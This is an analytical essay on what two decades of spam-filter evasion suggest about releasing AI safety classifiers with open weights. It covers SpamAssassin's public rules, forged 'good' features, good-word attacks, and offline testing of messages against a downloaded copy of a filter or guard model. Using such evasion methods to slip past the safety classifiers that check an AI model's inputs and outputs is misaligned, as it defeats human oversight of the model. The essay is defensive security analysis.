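# What two decades of spam filtering predict for openly released safety classifiers

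## What are spam filters and guard models, and what does an attacker gain when one is public?

A spam filter is a program that sorts incoming email into spam (unwanted bulk mail) and ham (legitimate mail). A guard model is a classifier that checks whether the text or images going into or coming out of an AI system break a safety policy. Several developers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, have released guard models with open weights, so anyone can download the parameters and run the models themselves.

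Anyone can download an openly released safety classifier, including people who want to get past it. Operators of email systems have faced the same problem for more than twenty years. SpamAssassin, a widely used filter, is free software, and spammers can read its rules as easily as system administrators can. How well that history applies to safety classifiers depends on how each kind of classifier works and what an outsider can learn from a copy.

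### How a spam filter reaches a verdict

Each SpamAssassin rule tests for one feature of a message, such as three exclamation marks in the subject line, and has a positive or negative score. The program adds up the scores of all the rules that match and flags the message if the total reaches a threshold. The default threshold in the SpamAssassin manual is 5.0, which the developers describe as quite aggressive. They suggest 8.0 or 10.0 for an internet provider that filters many people's mail.

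LISTSERV Maestro's *Message Spam Rating*, a help page for newsletter senders, reproduces a SpamAssassin report on a message that scored 12.2 points at a site with a threshold of 6.0. Some of the points came from wording and layout, with 2.4 for a disguised reference to a pain-relief drug and 1.5 for pictures with very little text around them. Another 7.0 points came from four rules that check the message's links against blocklists, enough on their own to classify the message as spam.

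Administrators can change any of these scores. *Adjusting Rule Scores*, a page on SpamAssassin's wiki, says that a medical organisation needs lower scores on drug-related rules than most people do, and that a mortgage broker needs lower scores on rules about debt. Two sites that run the same public filter can therefore classify the same message differently.

The other main kind of filter gets its scores from data. Someone supplies a pile of messages already sorted into spam and ham, and the program counts how often each word turns up on each side. The most popular version is naive Bayes. The "naive" part is an assumption that words occur independently of one another within spam and within ham. That is false of real language, but it lets the program multiply the evidence word by word, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical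 Spam Filters*, give the score in a form equivalent to this:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})}+\sum_{i}\log\frac{P(\text{word}_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(\text{word}_i\mid\text{legit})}$$

The first term reflects the share of incoming mail that is spam. Each word adds a weight, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. If the total exceeds a threshold, the filter treats the message as spam.

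Consider the message "Order cheap pills by Tuesday". The figures in this example are invented, and the logarithms are natural. Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the first term is zero.

| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of ham containing it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| order | 6% | 3% | +0.69 |
| cheap | 8% | 1% | +2.08 |
| pills | 5% | 0.1% | +3.91 |
| by | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Tuesday | 1% | 5% | −1.61 |

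The total is 5.07, or odds of about 160 to 1 that the message is spam. A filter with a threshold of 3 (odds of about 20 to 1) would block it. The full formula can also count absent words, which the example ignores. "Tuesday" is a good word, meaning that it lowers the score because it is typical of ham.

Lowd and Meek note that the classifier consists of weights and a threshold. Anyone who has those numbers can score any message by hand.

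The two kinds of filter are often used together. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, contrasts SpamBayes, which relies on learning alone, with SpamAssassin, which uses a learned score as only one part of its strategy.

Both kinds make the same two errors. A false positive is a legitimate message that the filter blocks, and a false negative is a spam message that it lets through. Lowering the threshold blocks more spam but also more legitimate mail. SpamBayes adds a third label, "unsure", for borderline messages, but Nelson and colleagues point out that a user with too much unsure mail is hardly better off than one with no filter.

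### What a guard model does

Typically, the guard classifies a user's message to a chatbot before the main model receives it. If the message passes, the main model writes a reply, and the guard classifies the reply before the user sees it. When the guard finds a violation, the service can refuse or pass the case to a human reviewer. A service may also check only the user's messages or only the model's replies.

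The guard is usually a language model with additional training for this one task. It has millions or billions of parameters, and nobody can read a word's weight from them as one can with naive Bayes. An attacker who has the file can still run the guard on any input and see the verdict, without understanding how the parameters produce it.

Many guards have a fixed policy. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) calls these models "prebaked" because their developers decided during training what counts as unsafe, and a service that wants a different definition generally has to retrain the model. The gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take the policy as written text alongside each item they classify. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes them as interpreting "a developer-provided policy at inference time" (when the guard runs). A service can therefore change its policy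 by editing a document.

Such a policy is fairly short. It covers definitions, what violates the policy, what doesn't, and a few borderline examples. OpenAI's early tests suggested that 400 to 600 tokens (words or pieces of words) works best. One of the guide's sample policies is for spam. It rates an unsolicited plug for an online course as medium confidence and a request for someone's password as maximum severity.

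OpenAI warns that this flexible guard may need more time and computing power than other classifiers, and that a traditional classifier trained on thousands of examples will probably do better on its own task. The company first runs small, fast classifiers to select the content that the guard should check.

Publishing a guard creates a security problem only when the attacker cannot switch the guard off. A person who runs an open-weight main model on their own computer can leave the guard out, so keeping it secret would not stop them. In a hosted service, the company runs both the main model and the guard, and the user cannot switch the guard off. Spam filters have always been like this, because the recipient or the recipient's provider runs them and the sender cannot switch them off.

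### What an attacker can try

In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) sort attacks on learned classifiers along three axes. The first is whether the attack corrupts the training data (Causative, now usually called poisoning) or exploits the mistakes of the finished classifier (Exploratory). The second is whether it aims at misses or false alarms. The third is whether it targets one particular message or can succeed with any message of a broad class. The axes are independent, so there are at least eight kinds of attack.

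In one of their examples, a spammer poisons a filter to cause a miss. The spammer plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends harmless mail with the same words rearranged, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks only at individual words cannot distinguish the two. If it trains on the harmless version as ham, the pitch may get through later. Attackers can also benefit from false alarms. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who poisons a client's filter so that it blocks rival bids.

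Most real spam has been less elaborate than this. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) observes that spammers' known attacks tended to try to get spam past the filter rather than tamper with its training, either by disguising spam-like words or adding content that isn't typical of spam.

Releasing a guard's weights mainly helps an attacker find inputs that the guard gets wrong. Downloading a copy doesn't let them change the one that the service runs. To poison that one, they would need the service to retrain on material they had supplied.

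### Three levels of knowledge

The more closely an attacker's copy matches what the service runs, the more it helps. It helps most when the service uses a public guard unchanged, with the default threshold and, if the guard takes a written policy, a policy that is also public. The attacker can then predict every verdict the guard will give.

An attacker is in a weaker position when the defender has privately altered the public filter or guard model. The service may have trained the guard further on its own examples, moved the threshold, or written its own policy. SpamAssassin with local scores is one example, and a public learning filter that someone has trained on their own mail is another. The attacker knows a classifier similar to the one in use but has to guess how similar it is.

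An attacker in the weakest of the three positions can only send queries, or test inputs, to the live system and learn from what it blocks. Lowd and Meek also consider spammers who cannot even do that and must make educated guesses about which words a filter treats as signs of legitimate mail. An attacker with a copy can usually send queries too, since a hosted service has to accept input from its users.

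The US standards agency uses similar categories. NIST (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, a black-box attacker as one with minimal or no knowledge, and a gray-box attacker as anything in between. Someone who has a guard's parameters but not its training data is therefore a gray-box attacker. The missing data hardly matters for evading the guard, because the parameters determine every verdict, so having them amounts to white-box access. NIST considers white-box attacks to rest on very strong assumptions and to be useful mainly for testing a system against the worst case. But when a service runs a public guard unchanged, an attacker can get this access by downloading the guard.

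Anyone who downloads a filter can test inputs offline on their own copy, as often as they like, and send only the ones that pass. Spammers did this routinely. *The Underground Economy of Spam* describes 16 servers that Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues obtained in August 2010. The servers belonged to the operators of Cutwail, a network of hijacked computers that, by one estimate, had sent 46.5% of the world's spam at its peak in May 2009. Thirteen were command servers, which gave the hijacked machines their instructions, and each of these ran its own copy of SpamAssassin. When a customer wrote a new message template, the software automatically ran it through the filter, and the customer could adjust it until it passed. The presence of the software doesn't show how much more spam reached inboxes as a result.

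The defender can't see tests that an attacker runs on their own machine. These tests leave no entry in the defender's logs, use no quota, and involve no account that could be suspended. Queries to a live filter do reach the defender, who can count them, slow them down, or keep them as examples for retraining. Barreno and colleagues note that a spammer who tries many variants on a live filter has to avoid looking anomalous because of the volume. A spammer with a copy of the filter can try a million variants offline and send only one that works, so the defender never sees the rest.

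A message that passes the sender's own copy of a filter may still be blocked by the recipient's. Senders of legitimate newsletters also test offline, and LISTSERV Maestro warns them that even a perfect score is only a guideline, because recipients' filters may have different settings or use entirely different criteria. Likewise, text that passes an attacker's copy of a public guard model may be blocked by a service that has altered the model.

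### What would the key be?

Cryptographers settled a similar question long ago. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher system should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure when the attacker knows everything about it except the key. The key can be the only secret because it is small and easy to replace, and everything else is useless without it.

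Huang and colleagues apply the principle to learning systems by considering what a defender might hide. They advise designers to assume that the attacker knows the algorithm. SpamBayes, for example, had already published its source code. Secret randomness might help if it had a real effect on the classifier's decisions, but they knew of no strong guarantees for this. A defender could also hide which features the classifier uses, but many features are standard, and an attacker can approximate the unusual ones with simpler ones.

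Barreno and colleagues consider the training data the most reasonable thing to treat as secret, since organisations often protect their users' data already. But they note that the data has to resemble the mail people really receive, and an attacker can collect similar mail. Lowd and Meek similarly argue that a spammer who lacks a naive Bayes filter's training messages can still approximate its weights from public collections of text.

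Once a developer has published a guard's weights, hiding the training data no longer conceals how the guard decides. A service can still hide what it has added: its threshold, its further training, its written policy, and any signals it uses besides the content, such as account history. The policy looks the most like a key because it is short, each service can have its own, and, according to OpenAI, a service can replace it without retraining.

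Unlike a cipher key, which is normally worthless unless it is exactly right, a policy that is nearly right predicts most of the verdicts, because any two sensible policies against the same harm will agree on the clear cases. A service also can't pick its policy at random, as it would a key, since the policy has to describe what the service wants to stop. The other secrets have a milder version of the same weakness. For example, a slightly wrong guess at the threshold gives the wrong answer only for items that score close to it.

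Huang and colleagues also warn against the opposite mistake, which is to assume that the attacker knows things no real attacker would know, and to lose hope as a result. Secrets of this weaker kind can still make an attack slower and more expensive. Barreno and colleagues therefore recommend limiting what outsiders know, though they expect some attackers to get through anyway by combining what they already know with what they learn from queries.

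## Did publishing a filter's rules help spammers?

Publishing SpamAssassin's rules helped spammers, though less than one might expect. Spammers soon exploited the rules that lowered a message's spam score, but many of the rules that raised it kept catching spam for months or years after they were published.

SpamAssassin is the closest historical case to an openly released guard model. Much of the evidence about how spammers responded to its public rules comes from its developers, who disagreed about whether to keep rules secret.

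### The argument over secrecy

In *Rules Project*, a page on SpamAssassin's wiki, Loren Wilton and Justin Mason discussed what happens to a rule once spammers can read it. Wilton had noticed that people could describe a rule on the project's public mailing lists, even in some detail, without making it less effective. But when someone posted the rule's text, the rule lost about 80% of its effectiveness, usually within about 16 hours, and was virtually useless within a week. Some rules recovered a little after a few months, and in rare cases posting the text had no effect.

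Anyone could download and read SpamAssassin's rules, and Wilton saw no sign that the downloads did any harm. He found this "moderately strange".

He gave no counts, so the 80% is an experienced user's impression. Posting may not have caused all of the loss. People tend to post a rule while a particular spam campaign is getting through their filters, and the rule stops matching anything when the campaign ends. That would explain why some rules recovered, if the spammer later reused an old template, but not why rules that people only described kept working. More likely, a post gave spammers a fresh and specific warning. A spammer who had only the download needed to run the filter on their own mail to learn which of its hundreds of rules mattered, and many probably didn't bother.

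Mason, who started SpamAssassin, agreed that exposure was a problem but saw no way to avoid it. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts the project, requires open development. He would keep information secret if it could help convict a major spammer or a seller of spamware, the software that composes and sends spam. He didn't think it was worth hiding something that would only improve filtering for a few months at a few sites.

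One of his reasons was that secrecy hadn't protected AOL, then one of the largest email providers. AOL's hash-sharing system computed a short fingerprint (a hash) of each known spam message and blocked further copies with the same fingerprint. In 2002 and 2003 spammers added scraps of random text to their messages so that every copy had a different fingerprint. SpamAssassin's developers assumed that these "hash-busters" were a response to Razor and Pyzor, two open-source systems of the same kind. About a year later they learned from a spamware program's documentation that its author had actually wanted to beat AOL's secret system. Apache SpamAssassin's *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?* suggests that spammers worked out how to do this by trial and error, possibly by sending variations of a message to their own AOL accounts.

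The documentation is good evidence of what the spamware's author was trying to beat. The developers' account of how spammers learned about AOL's system is a plausible guess. Apache SpamAssassin's published list of tests eventually included one for the hash-busters inserted by a spamware program called Send-Safe. That test could add up to 4.3 points to a message's spam score, so a spammer who used these hash-busters to get past AOL became easier for SpamAssassin to catch.

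Mason also thought that many spammers couldn't respond to a new rule even if they read it. Most of them hadn't written their own spamware, and many were running pirated copies, which they couldn't update. When a rule detected a quirk of the spamware, its developer had to release a fix and the customers had to install it. According to Apache SpamAssassin, this could take several months, and many spammers kept using old versions for years.

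Some spammers didn't change their wording. One SpamAssassin rule matched the phrase "My Wife, Jody", which appeared in spam as far back as the 1990s. The rule kept matching new mail for many years. But SpamAssassin's developers knew of some spammers who followed their work, especially phishing gangs, who send fake messages to steal passwords and similar information.

Openness also helped the defenders. A rule that looks excellent on one person's mail often has weaknesses that appear when other people test it on theirs. When Mason gave a talk on spam forensics at a hacker conference, he found that quite a few people were already studying spam privately, and he wanted them to share what they knew. His main response to spammers who did adapt was to publish new rules faster. He said there were other techniques too, but he chose not to discuss them there.

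### A rule that lasted and a rule that didn't

Mason tested his view on a single rule in a 2005 blog post, *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule*. The rule, MIME_BOUND_DD_DIGITS, matched one format of the boundary string that mail software automatically generates to separate the parts of an email, such as the text and an attachment. Mason found that the rule matched 17.46% of the project's spam collection and none of its legitimate mail.

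A contributor proposed the rule on 15 May 2004, and it entered the public source code the next day. Version 3.0.0, which included it, came out in mid-September. The rule should have started to fail in late May if spammers were watching the source code, or in September if they looked only at releases. Mason graphed the rule's matches in two-hour windows from January 2004 to May 2005. Its effectiveness stayed about level during the four months before the release and then declined slowly. A year after publication, it was still matching a good portion of spam.

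Mason picked this rule to show that some very successful rules can last, so it isn't evidence of how long rules typically last. But it counts against the idea that spammers as a group read the source code and promptly fixed whatever the rules detected.

A rule by Warren Togami, another contributor, was useful for a much shorter time. In late 2010 he noticed that some spammers were getting past blocklists of spam websites by linking to copies of the sites in Google's cache, using addresses in an unusual format. Togami (2011) reports in *Issue #2* of his SpamAssassin newsletter that his rule for this format matched 1 to 4% of spam and no legitimate mail. He had published the rule on his blog in December and predicted that it would work until Google stopped the abuse of its cache. By about mid-January the format had disappeared from spam, although the cache was still open to abuse. Togami suspected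 that spammers knew about the rule and had changed their links, but he hadn't found the new version.

Both rules became public almost as soon as they were written. The difference may come from how hard each was to evade. A spammer can change a link's format by editing a template, but usually needs new software to change the boundary string. Togami had also announced his rule on a blog, which is close to what Wilton warned about, and two cases aren't enough to separate these explanations.

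### Forged signs of innocence

SpamAssassin's worst trouble with public rules came from rules with negative scores. Version 2.50, in early 2003, subtracted between 5 and 6.6 points for each of several features typical of legitimate mail. These included a PGP cryptographic signature, text laid out like a reply that quotes an earlier email, and a header naming a mail program such as Mutt or Pine. The default threshold for marking a message as spam was 5.0 points, so a single feature could cancel at least that many points from other rules.

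The developers had set the scores with a genetic algorithm, a program that tries many combinations of scores and keeps the ones that best separate spam from ham in a collection of past mail. Features that were common in the ham and rare in the spam greatly lowered a message's spam score. The procedure did not account for how easily a spammer could add those features to future mail.

*Some negative scores too low in 2.50 evolved scores* (2003), a thread in SpamAssassin's bug tracker, opens in early March with a warning that the negative scores would be "a very tempting way for spammers to get messages through". Within about two months, users were reporting forgeries, and one user had received spam with a total score below zero.

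On 7 May, David Skoll, who worked on another filtering product, advised users to set almost all the negative scores to zero. His mailing-list message, *Negative scores*, called widely known rules of this kind "just an invitation for spammers" and included a configuration that switched off more than 50 of them (Skoll, 2003). Lindquist (2003) replied in the same thread that a few spammers were faking the headers of several mail programs in one message. He called the issue probably the most frequently asked question on SpamAssassin's own list.

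Version 2.54 made the discounts smaller. On one developer's six-week-old test collection, the new scores lowered the share of spam caught from 87.7% to 86.7% and raised the number of false positives from four to five, out of about 17,700 legitimate messages. Another developer tried the new scores on 158 spam messages that earlier 2.5 versions had missed. The number with negative totals fell from 13 to zero, and the average score rose from 4.47 to 5.54, just over the threshold. The fix therefore made the filter slightly less accurate on older mail but somewhat more accurate on the spam that had been getting through.

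For version 2.60, the developers removed nearly every negative test that a spammer could forge. One of them wrote that such tests seemed "pretty much impossible as long as we are so popular".

The developers also became slightly more secretive. One didn't want version 2.54 to include proposed labels showing which negative rules were harder to forge, partly because the labels would give spammers more clues. He saw less need to limit scores at sites that computed their own, because spammers would find those scores harder to exploit.

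### The copyrighted haiku

SpamAssassin's developers trusted one easily copied mark because its owner, Habeas, had promised to sue anyone who misused it. The mark was a copyrighted haiku, which Habeas licensed to bulk mailers who promised not to send spam. The mailers put the poem in their email headers, and SpamAssassin eventually subtracted 8.0 points by default from the spam score of any message that contained it.

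Slashdot's *Habeas Seeks Poetic Justice for Trademarked Spam* reported that Habeas was already suing two marketers by April 2003. The threat of lawsuits seems to have deterred most spammers for a while. Skoll's long list of rules to switch off, posted that May, didn't include the haiku rule.

This changed in January 2004. *Archive for January 12, 2004* (2004), from the SpamSieve filter developer's blog, noted that spammers had begun using the headers to get through and that Habeas's promise to sue no longer seemed much of a deterrent. SpamSieve had also been treating the haiku as a sign of legitimate mail, and its users could now turn that off.

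The blog post *Spamassassin* describes at least 20 Viagra adverts that copied a public poem into their headers to get an 8.0-point discount. One of them scored 0.9, below the spam threshold of 5.0. Without the discount it would have scored 8.9. The filter's learned component accounted for 5.4 of those points at the blogger's settings, so without the discount the advert would have been caught even if the spammer had removed everything that triggered the other rules.

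The forgeries also affected what the filter learned. SpamAssassin could automatically train its learned component on messages it had scored as clearly spam or clearly ham. According to *SA rules adjustment*, a message to the developers of the Evolution mail program, users were reporting that SpamAssassin had learned some of the forged messages as ham. The person who opened the 2003 bug report had warned that large negative scores could have this effect.

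Habeas kept suing. *Spam Fighter Habeas Wins One* (2004) quotes a report on a federal judgment of $104,103 against a spammer who, the judge found, had copied Habeas's marks specifically to get round spam filters. But administrators couldn't wait for the courts. A month before that report, Skoll (2004) said in *Check this X-header out* that he too had set the haiku's score to zero.

These episodes suggest that spammers quickly exploit published negative rules, which lower a message's spam score, while published positive rules, which raise it, lose their value slowly. To exploit a negative rule, a spammer adds one thing and leaves the rest of the message alone, including the sales pitch and the link. To escape the positive rules, the spammer has to avoid triggering enough of them to get below the threshold, and some of them detect things the spammer needs. Spammers can exploit a learned filter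 much as they exploit negative rules, by adding "good words" that the filter associates with legitimate mail.

The distinction is only approximate, though. Togami's rule looked for evidence that a message was spam and failed within weeks, but the haiku, which was evidence that a message was legitimate, held up reasonably well for months while the lawsuits still frightened people. How difficult or risky it is for a spammer to change or fake a feature probably matters more than whether its score is positive or negative. One participant in the bug-tracker thread proposed ranking negative tests by how hard they were to forge. The easiest were headers that anyone could add, followed by sets of headers that had to agree with one another, and then records that the recipient's own mail server had written.

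SpamAssassin's openness was at most part of the reason the haiku failed. Habeas had to publish the poem for the scheme to work, and other filters honoured it, so spammers would have had good reason to copy it even if SpamAssassin had kept its scores secret.

### What happened to hundreds of rules

In *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006), Pu and Webb looked for broader patterns by running SpamAssassin on years of archived spam and counting how often each rule matched. They sorted 495 of the rules into three groups. They called a technique "extinct" if it declined to zero or nearly zero during the study, "co-existing" if spammers were still using it steadily at the end, and "complex" if its history was mixed or erratic.

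*Spam Construction Trends* (Irwin and Friedman, 2008) repeated the exercise on 169,274 spam messages. Some came from a personal mail server between 2003 and 2007, and the rest from the mail of about 3,000 school users in 2006 and 2007.

| Trend | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Extinct | 236 tests (48%) | 316 tests (51%) |
| Co-existing | 64 tests (13%) | 197 tests (31%) |
| Complex | 195 tests (39%) | 111 tests (18%) |

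Both studies put about half of the tests in the extinct group, but the definitions don't support the conclusion that spammers abandon about half of their techniques once a public filter detects them.

Pu and Webb hadn't published their method of sorting, so Irwin and Friedman wrote their own. Let $f(s,n)$ be the share of spam in month $n$ that matches test $s$, with $M$ months in all. They first added up the changes from month to month:

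$$c(s)=\sum_{n=1}^{M-1}\left|f(s,n)-f(s,n+1)\right|$$

A test with a large total was complex. Each of the others got a score that gave the most weight to recent months:

$$e(s)=\sum_{n=1}^{M}\frac{b(s,n)}{(M-n+1)^2}$$

Here $b(s,n)$ is 5 for a month in which the test matched up to 10% of spam, 10 if it matched between 10% and 80%, and 1 if it matched more than 80%. It is −10 for a month with no matches, or −1000 if that month was the last one. A test counted as co-existing if its total was positive and extinct otherwise.

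A test that never matched a message therefore counts as extinct, and so does a test for a technique that spammers had dropped before the study began. Neither formula includes the date the developers published the test. The results measure how stable spam was, and only indirectly how spammers responded to publication.

Irwin and Friedman warned against comparing the two studies closely. Pu and Webb had over ten times as many messages per month, from a wider range of sources. SpamAssassin had also changed, and only 383 of the 795 tests in its 3.1 versions remained in the 3.2 versions.

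### Six releases and twelve years of spam

Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), took the dates of the rules into account. They ran six SpamAssassin releases, from 2002 to 2009, on each of 2.2 million spam messages received between 1998 and 2010. They switched off the rules that consult blocklists because they couldn't reconstruct the blocklists' earlier contents.

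For every message, Guerra and colleagues recorded which of the six releases had the most matching rules. Release 3.2.0, which they date to January 2007, had the most for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but for under 30% of the spam from 2007. The rules introduced in each release had the most matches per message around the year it came out and fewer after that, except for those in the newest release, which spammers had had little time to react to. The researchers concluded that spammers notice when filters detect a technique and then rely on it less.

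They also compared how common individual techniques were before and after the release that first detected them. These are some of the largest changes in each direction:

| Technique | Year of release | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid message ID of the Outlook type | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
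| Drugs mentioned in the sender's name | 2009 | 1% | 8% |
| Sending computer's name contains four numbers | 2007 | 2% | 9% |

Several of the techniques that vanished were mistakes in forged headers. Spammers lose nothing by correcting an invalid date, once their software allows it. Five of the ten growing techniques Guerra and colleagues list concern the name the sending computer gives when it connects to a mail server. Spammers in these years were moving to networks of hijacked computers, many on home connections, which could have made those five techniques more common whatever SpamAssassin did.

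Guerra and colleagues then grouped the messages by which releases had caught them. In one group, 36% of the archive, the first three releases caught no more than 7% of messages, and the last two caught about 99%. By 2010, three years after release 3.2.0, almost half of current spam still belonged to this group, even though a free and public filter could catch almost all such messages.

Another group, 12% of the archive, looks more like adaptation. Release 3.2.0 caught almost none of it. It made up less than 10% of spam each year until 2007, then grew until release 3.3.0 caught it in 2009. Both patterns make sense if many different people send spam, as Guerra and colleagues emphasise. Some change their methods quickly and others keep using old software.

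### Were spammers reacting to SpamAssassin?

The drop from over 65% to under 30% may be a reaction to the new release, but there are other possible explanations. Developers write rules to catch spam they have already seen, so a release tends to fit the previous year's spam best, even if no spammer reads it and spam just changes over time. "Best of the six" is also a relative measure, so a release can lose first place to a newer one and still catch the message.

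The figures for individual techniques have a related problem. Guerra and colleagues found that developers mostly wrote rules for kinds of spam that had reached about 10% of the total. If developers write a rule when a technique is near its peak, the technique will usually become less common later, even without the rule.

The archive itself changed during the period being compared. Bruce Guenter collected its spam with bait addresses that he planted for spammers to find. He explains in *SPAM Archive* that one of his traps accepted mail to any address at a domain, and during 2006 it received so much spam that he switched it off, which lowered the volume in 2007. Wang, Irani and Pu, who used the same archive in *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* (2013), attribute its 2006 spike to this trap. Guenter says the extra mail duplicated spam he was getting elsewhere, but thousands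 of duplicates still change the mix of spam in the archive. Guerra and colleagues noticed that the 2006 spam had "some peculiarities" that soon disappeared, and they attributed this to release 3.2.0, but some of the peculiarities may have disappeared because Guenter closed the trap.

Their release dates are also doubtful. They date version 3.1.0 to June 2005, but Apache SpamAssassin announced it on 14 September. They date version 3.0.0 to June 2004, but Mason's post dates it to mid-September. If their date for 3.2.0 is early by a similar margin, much of the 2007 spam arrived before the release that supposedly changed it.

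The decline of HTML obfuscation presents the same timing problem. Spammers used an email's formatting code to disguise words from filters while keeping them readable on the screen. The technique became common in 2003 and then slowly declined, which Pu and Webb attributed to better filters. Guerra and colleagues thought the timing supported this explanation, because SpamAssassin's rules for the technique first appeared in version 3.0.0, in 2004. But they also reported that the decline began at the end of 2003, before that version came out. Wang and colleagues found that the share of spam containing HTML pages also peaked in 2003 and was at a low point in 2006, so some of the decline may reflect less use of HTML in spam.

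Even if spammers did react, they may not have been reacting to SpamAssassin. AOL and other large providers ran their own closed filters, and spammers had reason to abandon a technique that failed against those, whatever SpamAssassin did. When spammers began adding hash-busters, for example, SpamAssassin's developers saw the messages change and for about a year believed a plausible but wrong explanation involving open-source filters. A researcher who has only the archived messages would find the cause even harder to identify. Measuring the effect of publishing the rules would require comparing a public filter with a secret one of similar quality and popularity, and none of the three studies does this.

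An archive built from bait addresses may also make spammers look less responsive to filters than they were. Spammers who send to every address they can collect will appear in it constantly, while those who choose addresses more carefully, and who may also take more care over filters, will appear less often. Irwin and Friedman's messages came from real users' accounts, but part of their collection contained only spam that had already got past another server's checks.

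Two studies from 2004 suggest that spam changed slowly. Guerra and colleagues describe Sullivan's analysis of how 2,500 spam messages scored on SpamAssassin's tests. One summary measure that stayed stable over time captured 70% of the information in the results, and another that changed over time captured 16%. Sullivan concluded that the volatility of spam was a myth. *The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin* (2004), an undergraduate project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, found that the filter's effectiveness hadn't changed substantially over two years in which both the filter and spam had evolved. This is roughly what we would expect if the developers were keeping pace with spammers, though a student project covering two years is weak evidence.

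The offline testing found on the Cutwail servers that Stone-Gross and colleagues obtained is direct evidence that some spammers reacted to the public filter. Dark Reading reported that Cutwail sent 87.7 billion emails between 30 July and 25 August 2010. Only around 3.5% of mail servers flagged its mail as spam. That figure doesn't isolate the benefit of the testing, since there is no comparable figure for untested messages, and a server can accept an email and still put it in the recipient's spam folder. But the testing weakens Mason's 2005 suggestion that SpamAssassin wasn't a particularly big target, because it shows that by 2010 at least one major operation routinely made sure its emails could pass the filter.

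The case that publication did serious damage is therefore strongest for the negative scores. Users saw spammers forging the features that SpamAssassin rewarded, and the forgeries make little sense except as an attempt to lower their messages' spam scores. The evidence on the positive rules is mixed, with quick failures like Togami's, long survivals like Mason's, and statistics that fit several explanations.

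### SpamAssassin in 2025 and 2026

SpamAssassin is still public, and its developers still maintain it. They released version 4.0.2 on 30 August 2025. In a later status report, Apache SpamAssassin described "low to moderate activity", mostly bug fixes. Thirty-two people have permission to change the code, and the newest of them joined in March 2024.

The rules change much more often than the program. Developers write some of the updates by hand, and an automated system generates others by testing rules on spam and legitimate mail that volunteers supply. In 2011 Togami complained that only about 12 people were running the nightly tests the project used to set its scores, and that it badly needed more legitimate mail from people who weren't technical or didn't write in English. Spammers can download the updates too, but a spammer who tests messages on last month's copy may be testing against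 rules that the recipient's filter no longer uses.

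## How much does an attacker gain by learning what a filter has learned?

In a good word attack, a spammer adds words typical of ham to get a message past a learned filter. The invented message "Order cheap pills by Tuesday" scored 5.07 against a threshold of 3. If "meeting" appears in 1% of spam and 4% of ham, its weight is −1.39, and if "attached" appears in 2% of spam and 6% of ham, its weight is −1.10. Adding both words lowers the total to 2.58, so the filter lets the message through, even though that score still means odds of about 13 to 1 that it is spam. The message still offers cheap pills, and the weights of its original words haven't changed.

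The hard part for the spammer is finding out which words have negative weights. Someone with a copy of the filter can sort its weights and pick the words with the most negative ones. Everyone else has to guess or experiment, and the effort that takes is a measure of what a defender gains by keeping a filter secret.

### The price of not having a copy

Lowd and Meek measured this in 2005. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages from before May 2004, which Hotmail users had volunteered to label as spam or legitimate. They then tested the filters on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first eight days of May 2004. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy. Both methods give each word a weight and compare the total with a threshold, but maximum entropy chooses all the weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible.

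Lowd and Meek set the thresholds so that each filter blocked 10% of legitimate mail. That rate would be intolerable in a real service, though some of the apparent errors were mistakes in the users' labels. The filters were even more vulnerable at a rate of 5%.

They then rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. On this scale, adding words whose weights sum to −1 gets half of the blocked spam through. If the words on a spammer's list have an average weight of −0.05, for example, the spammer needs 20 of them.

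| How the attacker chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Makes things worse | Makes things worse |
| The commonest English words | 898 words or more | 845 words or more |
| Words much commoner in ordinary text than in spam | 112 words | 149 words |
| Quick search of the live filter | 59 words, 3,083 queries | 20 words, 4,262 queries |
| Thorough search of the live filter | 29 words, 61,982 queries | 9 words, 68,987 queries |
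| Reading the weights from a copy | 8 to 29 words, no queries | 2 to 9 words, no queries |

The last row is an inference from Lowd and Meek's figures, since they didn't test an attacker with a copy of the filter. Such an attacker can do at least as well as the thorough search. The most negative weight in the naive Bayes filter was −0.13, so reaching −1 would take at least eight words. In the maximum entropy filter it was −0.63, so reaching −1 would take at least two.

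Adding random dictionary words to spam backfired because spammers already used so many of them that a random word was more likely to count against a message than in its favour.

The figures of 112 and 149 words depend on some luck, because an attacker who gets no feedback can't tell which word list to use. Lowd and Meek made their lists by comparing public collections of ordinary English with a public archive of spam and picking words that were far more common in the ordinary text. Reuters news articles gave the best list against naive Bayes but the worst against maximum entropy, where the attacker would have needed 735 words. Old posts from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, gave the best list against maximum entropy and the worst against naive Bayes.

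An attacker can solve that problem by querying the filter. In a quick search, the attacker finds a message that the filter only just blocks, then adds dictionary words to it one at a time. If the message gets through, the added word has a negative weight. A thorough search also ranks these words by strength, but it takes many more queries.

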